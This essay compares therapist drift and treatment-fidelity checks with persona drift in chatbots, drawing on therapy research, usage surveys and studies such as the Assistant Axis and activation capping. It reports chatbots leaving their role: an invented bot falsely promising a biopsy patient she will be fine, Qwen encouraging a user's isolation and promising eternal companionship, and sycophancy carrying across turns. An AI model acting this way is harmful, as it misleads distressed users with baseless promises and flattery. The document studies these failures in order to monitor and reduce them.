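# Therapist Drift and Treatment Fidelity Monitoring as a Model for Keeping Chatbots in Role

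## Why therapy's checks are proposed for chatbots

Therapist drift occurs when a psychotherapist fails to deliver a treatment despite having the training and resources to do so. The profession checks for it partly by having other clinicians listen to recorded sessions and rate them for treatment fidelity, which is how closely the treatment given matches the one intended. Chatbots built on large language models can also leave their role during a long conversation. A role is what a therapist or chatbot should and should not do for the person in the conversation. Many people now turn to chatbots when they are distressed, and some researchers have begun to check chatbots in the ways therapists check their own work.

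In an invented conversation of eighteen turns, where a turn is one message and the reply to it, a woman writes to a general-purpose chatbot late in the evening that she is waiting for a biopsy result and can't sleep. In its first few replies, the chatbot restates her worry and asks what the waiting has been like. She asks about the odds, and in its sixth reply the chatbot tells her that many such lumps turn out to be harmless and that her doctor can say more about hers. She writes back that statistics are not much use at one in the morning. In its twelfth reply, the chatbot says that everything she has described sounds as if it will turn out all right. She asks it to just tell her. In its eighteenth reply, it writes, "You're going to be fine. I promise. And I'll be here whatever happens."

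The chatbot leaves its role in the eighteenth reply. It has no access to the biopsy result, so its guarantee has no basis, and the company that runs it can change or withdraw the service at any time. The twelfth reply is harder to classify. It presents a guess as a reading of the evidence, and a strict rater might already mark it down, but it is only a small step from the sixth reply, and the eighteenth is only a small step further. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran simulated conversations of this kind and found that models overstepped mainly by guaranteeing safety. They note that a frightened person can hear such a guarantee as a medical conclusion. The woman may sleep better that night but may also decide to put off the follow-up appointment.

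### Manuals and recordings

A psychotherapy is manualised when its developers have written a treatment manual detailed enough for different therapists to deliver the same treatment. The manual sets out the treatment's purpose, its steps in order, and often what the therapist should avoid. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) gives two examples. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the therapist orients the client, the client revisits the traumatic memory in imagination, and the two then work through what came up. In cognitive restructuring, a part of cognitive behavioural therapy, the client identifies an automatic thought, the therapist challenges it with questions, and the client builds a more balanced thought to replace it.

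A therapist following a manual still chooses the words, but the manual makes some kind replies wrong. A therapist doing cognitive restructuring with the woman in the example would treat "this must be cancer" as a thought to examine. Saying "You're going to be fine" gives her a conclusion without that examination. The same paper warns that a chatbot can make this sort of mistake in fluent, empathetic prose while claiming to follow the protocol.

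Nobody outside the room can judge what a therapist did without a record of the session. An audio or video recording, made with the client's consent, lets another clinician hear it. In the clinical trials behind *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), participants agreed to audio recording, and the researchers transcribed the sessions on their own machines and removed identifying details before any analysis. Expert raters then scored the sessions for fidelity.

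Raters work from a form. *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026) describes a 25-item form for acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful thoughts while acting on what they value. Some items cover what the therapist should do, such as helping the client clarify values, and others cover things that don't belong in the treatment, such as lecturing. The paper also notes that expert rating takes a lot of time and is hard to scale.

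### How a chatbot produces a reply

The company running a chatbot gives the language model instructions that describe its role, usually hidden from the user. Software adds the conversation so far after those instructions, ending with the newest message, and the model extends this text a piece at a time until its reply is complete. At the next turn, the process repeats with that reply and the user's new message included. The developer shaped the model's general habits, including what it refuses to do, during earlier training.

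In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the instructions they wrote for ARC, a voice assistant for older adults. The instructions specify the steps of each session, the safety limits and the manner of speaking. The software adds a profile of the participant, drawn from a survey, and summaries of earlier sessions. The instructions resemble a treatment manual, and the profile and summaries resemble case notes.

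A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. When the chatbot in the example writes its eighteenth reply, its input includes the hopeful guess from the twelfth and every plea that followed. The conversation also keeps growing while the instructions stay the same length. This could cause gradual drift, but measurements are needed to establish whether it does.

OpenAI acknowledged a problem of this kind in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which it published on 26 August after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company explained that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation lengthens, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give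 an answer that goes against the safeguards.

OpenAI has since reported progress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm that it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), it announced a 50% improvement in safe responses for long conversations on the same subjects. A rate above 95% cannot rise by 50%, so if the improvement refers to the rate of safe replies, the two tests evidently used different cases or standards. Because the May update gives no starting rate, it is impossible to say how often the model still failed. OpenAI describes recognizing risk that emerges slowly as a difficult, long-term challenge.

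These efforts also target particular dangers. The October work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and the May work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The woman waiting for her biopsy result has expressed no suicidal intent or delusion. "I'll be here whatever happens" might count as encouraging reliance. "You're going to be fine" falls outside all of these categories, although it matters more than the first statement if she believes it.

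### Assistants, companions and treatment products

Whether a reply leaves the role depends on what the system is for, and three kinds of system have rather different purposes.

A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, helps with whatever the user brings, from spreadsheets to grief. People use it for emotional support, though that is not its main purpose. In a study of how people use Claude for such conversations, Anthropic wrote that it had not designed Claude for emotional support and connection. OpenAI does train ChatGPT for these conversations. In its published example of a good reply to an emotionally attached user, the chatbot explains that it is there to add to what other people give, not to replace them. A chatbot that promises to always be there for the user departs from that standard.

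A companion product, such as Character.AI, offers conversation with a character, often as an ongoing relationship. Constant availability is much of the appeal, and the maker might well regard "I'll be here whatever happens" as the product working properly, even though nobody can keep that promise. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that posting on an online forum of Character.AI users rose to more than 30 times its usual hourly rate during a service outage. Across such outages, large numbers of posts described symptoms of withdrawal, including anxiety and restlessness. A rater would judge "I'll be here whatever happens" in opposite ways depending on whether they used the maker's idea of the companion's role or a clinician's.

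A treatment product delivers a defined intervention. Woebot and Wysa are older examples, and ARC is a recent one, though its programme aims at general well-being in later life and the study did not test whether it works. Viranda and colleagues call ARC "closed-form", meaning that each session has set goals, required steps and an end point. This setting most resembles manualised therapy, and the researchers could check the transcripts against the plan. Over three days, 80 older adults completed 473 sessions. ARC's lapses were mostly omissions of required components, and it departed from the protocol much less often. Omissions are easy to miss because nothing in the transcript looks alarming. The sessions averaged only six minutes, however, so the study provides little evidence about long emotional exchanges.

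Therapy's checks therefore fit treatment products best, but the public mostly uses other chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, while about one in ten or fewer use Character.AI. A person who writes to a chatbot is probably using one that has no treatment manual.

### How many people use chatbots for support

The estimates vary widely, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and in the groups they cover. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a chart from the same survey, shows that 4% use them for companionship. One in five adults under 30 reported getting emotional support from chatbots, according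 to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

About half of US adults use chatbots, so one in ten adults is roughly one in five users. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a higher figure from another study, nearly a third of adults who use generative AI. That study also counted coping advice and other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. In Britain, AISI found that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes within a year, which included companionship and social interaction. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

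Young people's use of chatbots for emotional support is growing quickly. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. The journal article behind RAND's announcement, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), found that 42.8% of these chatbot users sought such advice at least monthly. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026).

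Seeking support makes up a small share of chatbot use. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. That is still nearly 48 million messages a day, too many for expert raters to read. The surveys of people who have sought support didn't measure how long their conversations lasted, so the number who talk long enough to encounter the problem OpenAI described is unknown.

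Two of the RAND findings are directly relevant to the case for monitoring. Of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot, 63% had told nobody, so in most cases no parent or clinician could have noticed if a conversation went wrong. And 92% rated the advice as somewhat or very helpful, as the woman in the example would probably have rated the eighteenth reply. The researchers suggest these ratings may reflect the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users.

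### The argument for borrowing the checks

The case for carrying therapy's checks over to chatbots can be set out in four premises.

1. A therapist and a chatbot can each leave a defined role gradually.
2. The departure shows in the transcript.
3. An outside rater can detect it there.
4. Correction then helps the person in the conversation.

If all four premises hold, monitoring like that used for therapists should protect people who use chatbots. The following sections test these premises and separate findings about therapists from findings about chatbots, since a result about one is at best a reason to look for the same thing in the other.

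The approach has some weak points. A system can leave a defined role only if somebody has defined one, and for companion chatbots it is not obvious who should. A transcript of a typed conversation holds every word exchanged, whereas an audio recording of therapy misses the therapist's face, but checking transcripts one at a time can still miss problems. OpenAI's May 2026 update describes risks that become visible only across several separate conversations, each of which looks harmless alone. Raters are fallible too. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies to people in serious distress as desirable or undesirable for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. They would presumably agree less often about a reply like the twelfth in the example.

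The argument depends most on the last premise, which has the least evidence behind it. A supervisor who hears a therapist giving empty reassurance can raise it that week, and the therapist can correct it with the same client at the next session. A company that finds the eighteenth reply in its logs can rewrite the instructions or retrain the model, which may help the next user, but the woman has already read that reply. Blocking it before it reached her would require a rater that can correctly distinguish comfort from a false promise within seconds. No published trial appears to have tested whether either kind of monitoring benefits chatbot users.

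## Therapist drift and its causes

The case for applying therapy's checks to chatbots starts with the claim that therapists leave their role gradually. Glenn Waller, a clinical psychologist at the University of Sheffield, named this problem in *Evidence-based treatment and therapist drift* (2009). His subject was cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which asks clients to test their beliefs and change what they do. He argued that drift is common and usually involves a move from "doing therapies" to "talking therapies". The sessions continue, often pleasantly, but the therapist leaves out the tasks that should bring about change.

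Waller and Turner (2016), in *Therapist drift redux*, define drift as either omitting treatment or delivering it inadequately, whether or not the therapist is aware of it. Their definition assumes that the therapist has the necessary training and resources, so it excludes therapists who never learned the treatment or whose clinics fund too few sessions. Parker (2016), in *Therapist drift in the treatment of anxiety disorders*, a doctoral thesis that Waller supervised, adds that a departure counts as drift only when no evidence supports it. A therapist who switches to a technique that research favours for a particular client is therefore adapting the treatment rather than drifting.

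Most of the research concerns CBT, so the findings may not hold for other kinds of therapy. Much of the research also consists of surveys in which therapists describe their own work.

### Calming a client who needs to face the fear

In exposure therapy, a client with an anxiety disorder deliberately faces what they fear, usually working up from easier situations to harder ones. *Therapist factors associated with intent to use exposure therapy* (Langthorne, Beard and Waller, 2023) describes it as highly effective for a broad range of anxiety problems but widely underused.

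Suppose a man with panic disorder believes that a racing heart means he is about to collapse. His therapist asks him to run up and down the stairs until his heart pounds, then stand still and see what happens. Within a minute he is frightened and wants to sit down. A therapist who keeps to the treatment encourages him to wait, so he can learn that he won't collapse. If the therapist drifts, she tells him he is safe, teaches him to slow his breathing and spends the rest of the hour talking about his week at work. He leaves calmer and probably grateful, but he may now believe that slowing his breathing stopped him from collapsing.

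Therapists treating panic disorder often combine exposure with controlled breathing. *Correlates of Therapist Drift in Psychological Practice* (Speers, Bhullar and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Deacon and colleagues in which 41% of the therapists who had clients bring on feared bodily sensations also taught controlled breathing. No evidence shows that this improves the exposure, and for some clients the breathing can become a safety behaviour, meaning something a person does to prevent a feared outcome that also keeps them from learning whether it would have happened.

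"You're quite safe" resembles the chatbot's promise to the woman waiting for her biopsy result, since both bring quick relief. The comparison is limited because the man's fear is mistaken and he has agreed to test it, while hers may be correct and no exercise can settle it.

### How common drift is

Therapists who say they practise CBT often leave exposure out. Langthorne and colleagues cite a 2004 survey by Freiheit and colleagues in which 71% of therapists gave CBT as their orientation, but only 12 to 38% of them used exposure for anxiety disorders. They also cite a 2004 survey by Becker and colleagues of 207 psychologists about post-traumatic stress disorder. Psychologists trained in exposure were much more likely to use it, but even among those who were trained and interested in it, use was not widespread.

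Parker asked 173 CBT clinicians how often they used each of 26 techniques with anxious clients, and asked similar questions of 58 people who had received CBT for anxiety. He sorted the answers using thresholds from treatment manuals, lowered slightly in the clinicians' favour. "Textbook" CBT required, among other things, an agenda in more than 90% of sessions and homework in more than 75%. A looser standard, "CBT-lite", required an agenda in more than half of sessions, homework in more than a quarter and a modest amount of exposure.

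| | Clinicians' reports (173) | Clients' reports (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook CBT | 17.3% | 5.2% |
| CBT-lite | 41.0% | 6.9% |
| Below both standards | 41.6% | 87.9% |
| Average use of behavioural techniques, including exposure | 36% of sessions | 12% of sessions |

The thesis summarises the third row as about half of clinicians and nearly 90% of clients reporting inadequate treatment, though the clinicians' figure, 41.6%, is somewhat less than half. The clients surveyed were not those of the clinicians surveyed. Parker recruited the clients through anxiety charities and a university mailing list, and he warns that people in support groups may have had worse experiences than most. Some had seen a family doctor or a counsellor, and seven did not know their therapist's profession. The survey did not establish whether these practitioners had trained in CBT. The 87.9% is therefore a rough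 estimate of how many clients received inadequate CBT for any reason, and the share due to drift could be much smaller.

The clinicians' figures also have less to do with exposure than they first appear to. Of the 72 clinicians who fell below both standards, 44 did so because they missed the thresholds for general techniques such as agendas, homework and reading. Only 25 fell short on behavioural techniques. Parker acknowledges that his criteria may have produced this pattern.

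*Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders* (McElroy, Pezzino and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Waller and Turner's definition, because its therapists clearly had the training and support. It analysed a trial with 62 men who had substance use disorders and whom courts had ordered into treatment after violence against a partner. The therapists followed manuals, had two days of training and met a supervisor every week. Even so, the therapists of 25 men (40.3%) reported high drift. That percentage depends partly on where the researchers divided high from low, and therapists rating themselves may have understated their drift.

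High drift was associated with more substance use among men receiving CBT but not among men receiving drug counselling, and it did not predict violence in either group. The size of the association is hard to judge because McElroy and colleagues report a large effect for alcohol alone and a near-zero effect for alcohol and cocaine combined, even though their significance test for substance use suggests a strong association. They also note that the study did not randomly assign drift, so other differences between the cases could explain the result.

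### Why therapists hold back

In *Advarer mot snillisme i terapirommet* (Skjerdingstad, 2023), a Norwegian interview about therapists being too nice, Waller says that many therapists treat clients like glass Christmas baubles. The image comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1973 wrote of a "spun-glass theory of the mind", the fear that asking a client to change will break them. Waller and Turner reply that such a client may be extremely distressed for the rest of the week anyway, so a calm session does little to protect them.

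Deacon, Farrell and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing therapist reservations about exposure therapy*, developed a questionnaire to measure therapists' negative beliefs about exposure. Therapists with higher scores chose more cautious treatment for a hypothetical client with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores were very stable over six months but fell markedly after a workshop, so the beliefs seem to persist mainly when nobody challenges them. Meyer, Kelly and Deacon (2020), in *Therapist beliefs about exposure therapy implementation*, studied how therapists calm clients during exposure and recommended that training address the belief that clients need this calming to protect them.

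Surveys cannot show whether such beliefs make therapists cautious or whether cautious therapists adopt beliefs that suit them. Farrell, Deacon and colleagues (2013) tested this directly in *Do negative beliefs about exposure therapy cause its suboptimal delivery?* They taught 53 participants the basics of exposure, then gave each one information designed to make the treatment seem either safe, tolerable and ethical or the opposite. Each participant then ran an exposure session with someone playing a client. Compared with participants given the positive information, those given the negative information planned less ambitious steps, chose a less frightening task and tried harder to keep the client calm.

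This is the best evidence that beliefs cause some of the caution, because the researchers controlled what participants heard. But the participants were new to exposure and met only one pretend client. An experienced therapist might be harder to sway with a single set of warnings.

The therapist's own anxiety matters too. Waller and Turner note that in CBT neither therapist nor client knows for certain what will happen when the client tries something new, and both have to tolerate the uncertainty until the result is clear. Parker found that clinicians delivering textbook CBT were more comfortable with uncertainty than the others. In the meta-analysis by Langthorne and colleagues, more anxious therapists were less likely to use or favour exposure, with a correlation of −0.22 across seven studies. (A correlation of 0 means no association, while 1 or −1 means a perfect association.) The correlation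 for positive beliefs about exposure was larger, at 0.42 across 13 studies. Langthorne and colleagues rated the overall quality of the research as weak.

Many therapists also dislike manuals. According to Speers and colleagues, a survey of American psychologists published in 2000 found that 38% had an unclear idea of what a treatment manual was and only 7% used one often or almost exclusively. In a British survey published in 2013, the corresponding figures were 16% and 51%. Therapists who believe that manuals neglect the relationship with the client tend to think worse of them, but Waller and Turner point out that manuals commonly cover that relationship.

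Waller and Turner suspect that therapists overvalue their relationship with the client because doing so spares them the harder parts of treatment. They cite two meta-analyses in which the strength of the relationship correlated with outcomes at only 0.22 and 0.26, accounting for roughly 5 to 7% of the differences in clients' outcomes. They also cite studies in which early improvement led to a better relationship. Their point is fair, but the correlation between therapist anxiety and exposure is just as small, so by the same standard it is too weak to make anxiety the main explanation for drift.

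### How avoidance rewards both people

Waller and Turner explain drift as a loop in which client and therapist each escape something unpleasant. For the man with panic disorder, the loop would run as follows.

1. The therapist proposes running up the stairs.
2. The man becomes anxious and tries to avoid it, perhaps by bringing up an argument with his brother.
3. His distress makes the therapist anxious about hurting him or seeming unkind.
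4. The therapist puts the exercise off and asks about the brother.
5. Both feel better almost immediately.
6. The relief makes both more likely to do the same next week, and the man's fear of his heartbeat remains.

After enough rounds, the therapist may learn never to suggest the stairs. The sessions then contain no visible avoidance, because nobody proposes anything to avoid. A rater would have to notice what is missing, as with the components that the voice assistant ARC left out of its sessions.

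Waller wrote in the 2009 paper that this strategy leads to "long-term therapeutic immobility" (quoted in Baxter, 2009, *Turning talking therapies into doing therapies*). He told Skjerdingstad that saying "see you next week" is much easier than saying "this isn't working". The therapist's response to the client's distress also falls under countertransference, an older and broader idea about therapists' reactions to clients.

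The loop is plausible, and the experiment by Farrell and colleagues supports the step from worry to caution. The surveys support the rest only loosely, because anxiety may lead therapists to avoid exposure, but rarely practising exposure may also keep them anxious about it. To test the whole loop, researchers would need to track the therapist's and patient's anxiety through a session and see whether the therapist's relief predicted less exposure the following week.

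Speers and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found nine therapist characteristics that correlated with drift: knowledge, attitudes to research, anxiety, clinical experience, age, theoretical orientation, critical thinking, personality and cultural competency. Twenty of the studies concerned knowledge, but by definition a therapist who doesn't know a treatment cannot drift from it. Training raises the same problem. In the meta-analysis by Langthorne and colleagues, therapists with training in exposure scored 1.25 standard deviations higher than those without it on their use or opinion of exposure. The gap between CBT therapists and others was 0.76 standard deviations. Much of what the literature describes as drift may be a lack of training.

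### Whether drift is really a fault

Some therapists would describe drift as paying attention to the client. Muse, Walklet and colleagues (2025), in *UK therapist views of barriers and facilitators to evidence-based CBT practice*, collected written answers from 228 therapists who used CBT. Some considered evidence-based CBT rigid, poorly supported or insufficiently centred on the client, and preferred to combine methods by intuition. The American Psychological Association's definition of evidence-based practice gives them some support. It includes clinical expertise and the client's characteristics and preferences alongside research, so following a manual regardless of the client would not meet it.

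Waller and Turner accept that therapists need judgement to apply a protocol flexibly, but argue that judgement cannot replace the protocol. For example, therapists often depart from a treatment because a client has a second disorder, although the available evidence does not support doing so. They tend to attribute the departure to the client's severe symptoms or lack of motivation. Clients also seem more positive about exposure than therapists are, which weakens the claim that therapists omit it out of respect for clients' wishes.

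Their case against relying on judgement is weaker. It draws on a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones, but deciding what to do when a client is frightened on the stairs is a different task from predicting an outcome.

Whether a change is adaptation or drift may depend on what happens next. If the man's mother has just died, postponing the stairs for a week is a reasonable adaptation, but finding a new reason to postpone them every week is drift. Parker observes that therapists who drift often have no plan for getting back on track. A rater who heard only the session with the first postponement could not tell adaptation from drift.

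Another objection is that drift may not matter much. Good Medicine's *Therapist drift* (2016), a response to Waller and Turner, argues that if drift made therapy much less effective, therapists who adhered more closely to a treatment should get clearly better results, but it finds only weak links between adherence and outcome. It also does not find that therapists become less effective with experience, as they should if they drifted further each year.

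Waller and Turner cite some evidence that therapists become less effective after they qualify, but it comes from a meta-analysis published in 1982. In his interview with Skjerdingstad, Waller says that CBT for bulimia takes nearly 45 sessions on average, more than twice the recommended number, while other people wait for treatment. If that is right, drift makes others wait longer even when the client eventually recovers, although a long treatment could also reflect a difficult case.

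Miller, writing for the Beck Institute, which trains CBT therapists, distinguishes clinicians who drift over time from those who never learned the treatment properly. Langthorne and colleagues found no significant association between years of experience and the use of exposure (a correlation of −0.04), although gradual drift might be expected to make experienced therapists use it less. Older therapists did use it less or view it less favorably, perhaps because they first trained in other approaches. The evidence that therapists leave out parts of a treatment is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so gradually.

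These surveys also don't show whether therapists drift further over the course of treating one client, which would be the closest human counterpart to a long exchange with a chatbot. McElroy and colleagues came closest to measuring this. Their drift ratings covered twelve weekly sessions, but they combined the ratings into a single score for each client.

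## Drift in chatbot conversations

Gradual change is easier to study in chatbots than in therapists because researchers can run the same kind of conversation hundreds of times and, with some models, record the internal activity behind every reply. Much of this research concerns persona drift, in which a language model moves away from its trained or assigned character during a conversation. The trained character is usually a helpful assistant, and an assigned character comes from instructions that a company or user adds.

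Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured how well chatbots keep following an assigned instruction during a conversation. They had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to sound joyful. At each round they put a test question to one copy, and a short program checked whether the answer followed that copy's instruction. Across 200 conversations, compliance fell markedly within eight rounds, and the tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction.

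Li and colleagues suspected that drift came from what they called attention decay. When a language model produces the next piece of text, it gives a weight to each earlier piece, and the total weight on the instructions dropped from one turn to the next. This drop coincided with the drift, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists two other possible causes: competition from the rest of the conversation, and the model's tendency to please the user.

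Newer models drift too, though by very different amounts. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on a long coding session. A judge model (a language model that rates conversations against written criteria) scored how much each one still sounded like an assistant. On a scale from 0 to 3, drift ranged from slightly below zero to 0.83 points.

### How the Assistant Axis works

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines models' activations, the long lists of numbers they compute as they process text, as well as their replies. It uses the activations to measure how close a model is to its default character, in four steps.

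1. They asked the model 240 questions without giving it a character to play, and averaged its activations over the replies.
2. They asked the same questions while telling the model to play each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. A judge model picked out the replies in which it fully played the part, and they averaged the activations for each character.
3. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the default assistant. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, which they named the Assistant Axis.
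4. They projected the activations of any later reply onto this axis, which gives a single number. A high number means the reply resembles the default assistant, and a low one means it resembles the played characters.

Projection measures a reply's position along a single direction. Everything else about the reply, including whether it is true, can vary without changing that number.

A chatbot that moves away from the assistant end of the axis during an emotional conversation is probably not becoming more like a therapist. Lu and colleagues also pushed two base models, which had not yet been trained to be assistants, toward the assistant end. Those models then more often described their job as a supportive profession, such as therapist or consultant.

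### Which conversations moved the models

The main experiment tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open-weight models whose developers publish the files needed to inspect them. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each domain, Lu and colleagues wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models received no instructions, so any drift was away from their trained character.

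The models stayed close to the default assistant during coding and writing. They moved furthest from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, and this happened with all three models and all three simulated users. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to describe its inner experience tended to come just before replies far from the default. Practical questions and requests for edits kept the models near the default.

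Some conversations ended badly. In one, a simulated user told Qwen that they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen offered to listen "without judgment", then supported the user's plan to withdraw from other people, and eventually promised to be with the user forever. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. Qwen's promises were similar to the invented chatbot's "I'll be here whatever happens", but went further.

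Distance along the axis is still an imperfect sign of harm. Lu and colleagues asked models to play a role, then asked them a harmful question. The position of the first reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value) with the rate of harmful answers to the question that followed. But the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis could also miss harm if a model wrote "You're going to be fine" in the calm voice of an ordinary assistant, since nobody has shown that the axis would detect that sentence.

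The study has other limits. Language models played the users, although a person checked that the transcripts sounded natural. None of the three models tested was among the most capable available. ContextEcho found drift in coding sessions far longer than 15 turns, including one of 1,242 turns, so coding may prevent drift only for a while.

### A response to the latest message

If models drifted the way a therapist with a bad habit does, each reply would depend heavily on how far the model had already moved. Lu and colleagues converted each user message into numbers representing its meaning, then used them to predict the next reply's position on the axis and, separately, how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

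R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for position and 0.10 for the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the message it has just received and less on its previous position.

A message could predict the position of the reply that followed, but not how far that position had moved from the previous reply. The change between two replies depends on the message before each one, and the prediction used only the later message. Successive messages in a conversation about one painful subject are also much alike, so most of the changes are probably small and hard to predict. One would expect both results from a model that mainly responds to its current input.

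Similarly, in one of the case studies, the replies of a model playing another character moved back into the assistant's usual range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. In the invented conversation about the biopsy, if the woman stopped pleading and asked what to bring to her appointment, the chatbot might well also return to sober, practical answers, with no sign of the promise it had just made.

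The figures do not rule out a habit, though. The messages came from all four domains, so part of the high R² may reflect only the difference between a question about code and a disclosure of grief. A more direct test would be to send a model the same distressed message in the first turn and again in the fifteenth, then compare the replies.

### Why earlier turns still matter

A model that responds to its present input can still change gradually, because that input includes the whole conversation so far. Lu and colleagues note that the user's latest message depends on what came before. In the invented conversation, the chatbot's hopeful twelfth reply may have encouraged the woman to ask for a promise. Her request then pushed the chatbot further, even if it had no tendency to keep going in the same direction.

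A model can also copy its own earlier replies. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told 13 models to behave in one way, then inserted up to 50 earlier replies in which the assistant had done something else. For example, the instruction might ask for a casual style with emojis while the inserted replies were formal and academic. Each model then answered a new question.

On tasks that called for full, varied replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the instruction no more than half the time once there were two contrary examples. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that point at 22 examples and GPT-5.2 at 43. When GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering, it never fell that low, and it followed the instruction 92% of the time on average. Compliance dropped after far fewer examples when models only had to repeat a fixed phrase. A supportive conversation is closer to the varied tasks, which is mildly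 reassuring. Also, nobody inserts the first bad reply in real use, so the chatbot would have to produce it itself.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, came closer to testing for a habit, because they let the models produce their own replies. They asked three open-weight models a series of related questions and recorded whether each reply showed a particular behaviour, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. When the user suggested a wrong answer, a model was sycophantic 25% of the time if its previous reply had been sycophantic, and 11% of the time if it had not.

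Simhi and colleagues added the probability that a behaviour continues once it has appeared to the probability that it stays absent once it has been absent. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. It was 1.14 with wrong suggestions from the user and almost 1.6 for refusals to answer.

Some of this carryover could reflect similar questions coming one after another. Simhi and colleagues therefore took one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared its replies to the same question after different previous replies. The sum for sycophancy was still 1.13 when the user suggested a wrong answer and 1.20 when the user suggested a right one, so the previous reply had some influence. The effect faded when the conversation jumped between unrelated topics. With wrong suggestions, it was also close to absent in two commercial models, GPT-5 (1.05) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.99).

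These questions had short factual answers, so the experiment shows only that something like a habit can exist and that it is weak. Simhi and colleagues found the most carryover when the subject stayed the same, as it usually does in an emotional conversation.

OpenAI's observation that safeguards become less reliable in long exchanges has more than one possible explanation. The instructions may have less influence as the conversation grows, or the model may imitate a few of its own poor replies. A long conversation also gives a distressed user more chances to send the kind of message that would cause drift even in the first turn.

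### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift by editing the activations while a model was writing. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis. If a reply's activations fall below the minimum, the software raises them to it, and otherwise it leaves them alone. The formula is:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, h·v is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the minimum.

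Suppose there are only two activations, h = (2, 5), and the axis points along the first, so v = (1, 0). The projection is then 2. If the minimum τ is 3, the smaller of 2 − 3 and 0 is −1, and subtracting −1 × (1, 0) from h gives (3, 5). This raises the first activation to the minimum and leaves the second unchanged. If h were (4, 5), the smaller of 4 − 3 and 0 would be 0, so h would not change.

Real models have thousands of activations per layer. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, eight of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They set the minimum position at the 25th percentile of a large sample of replies, many of them from models playing characters. This was roughly the default assistant's average position.

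With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to push a model into a harmful character. Overall performance did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly. But Lu and colleagues chose the settings that best balanced safety and ability, so different prompts might give less favourable results.

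Lu and colleagues also replayed the worrying emotional conversations with the capped models, using the same user messages. The models still offered comfort, but they suggested that the user seek out other people, and Llama detected signs of serious distress that it had missed before. Lu and colleagues do not claim that these replies were the best possible, and a replay cannot show how a real person would have responded to them.

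Capping might also change more than intended. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust three parts of empathy separately: reacting to a person's feelings, interpreting them and exploring them further. In three models, adjusting one part also changed the others. Capping is a different intervention, and the emotional intelligence test showed no obvious loss, but a test with 171 problems may have been too coarse to detect a change in how a model comforts somebody.

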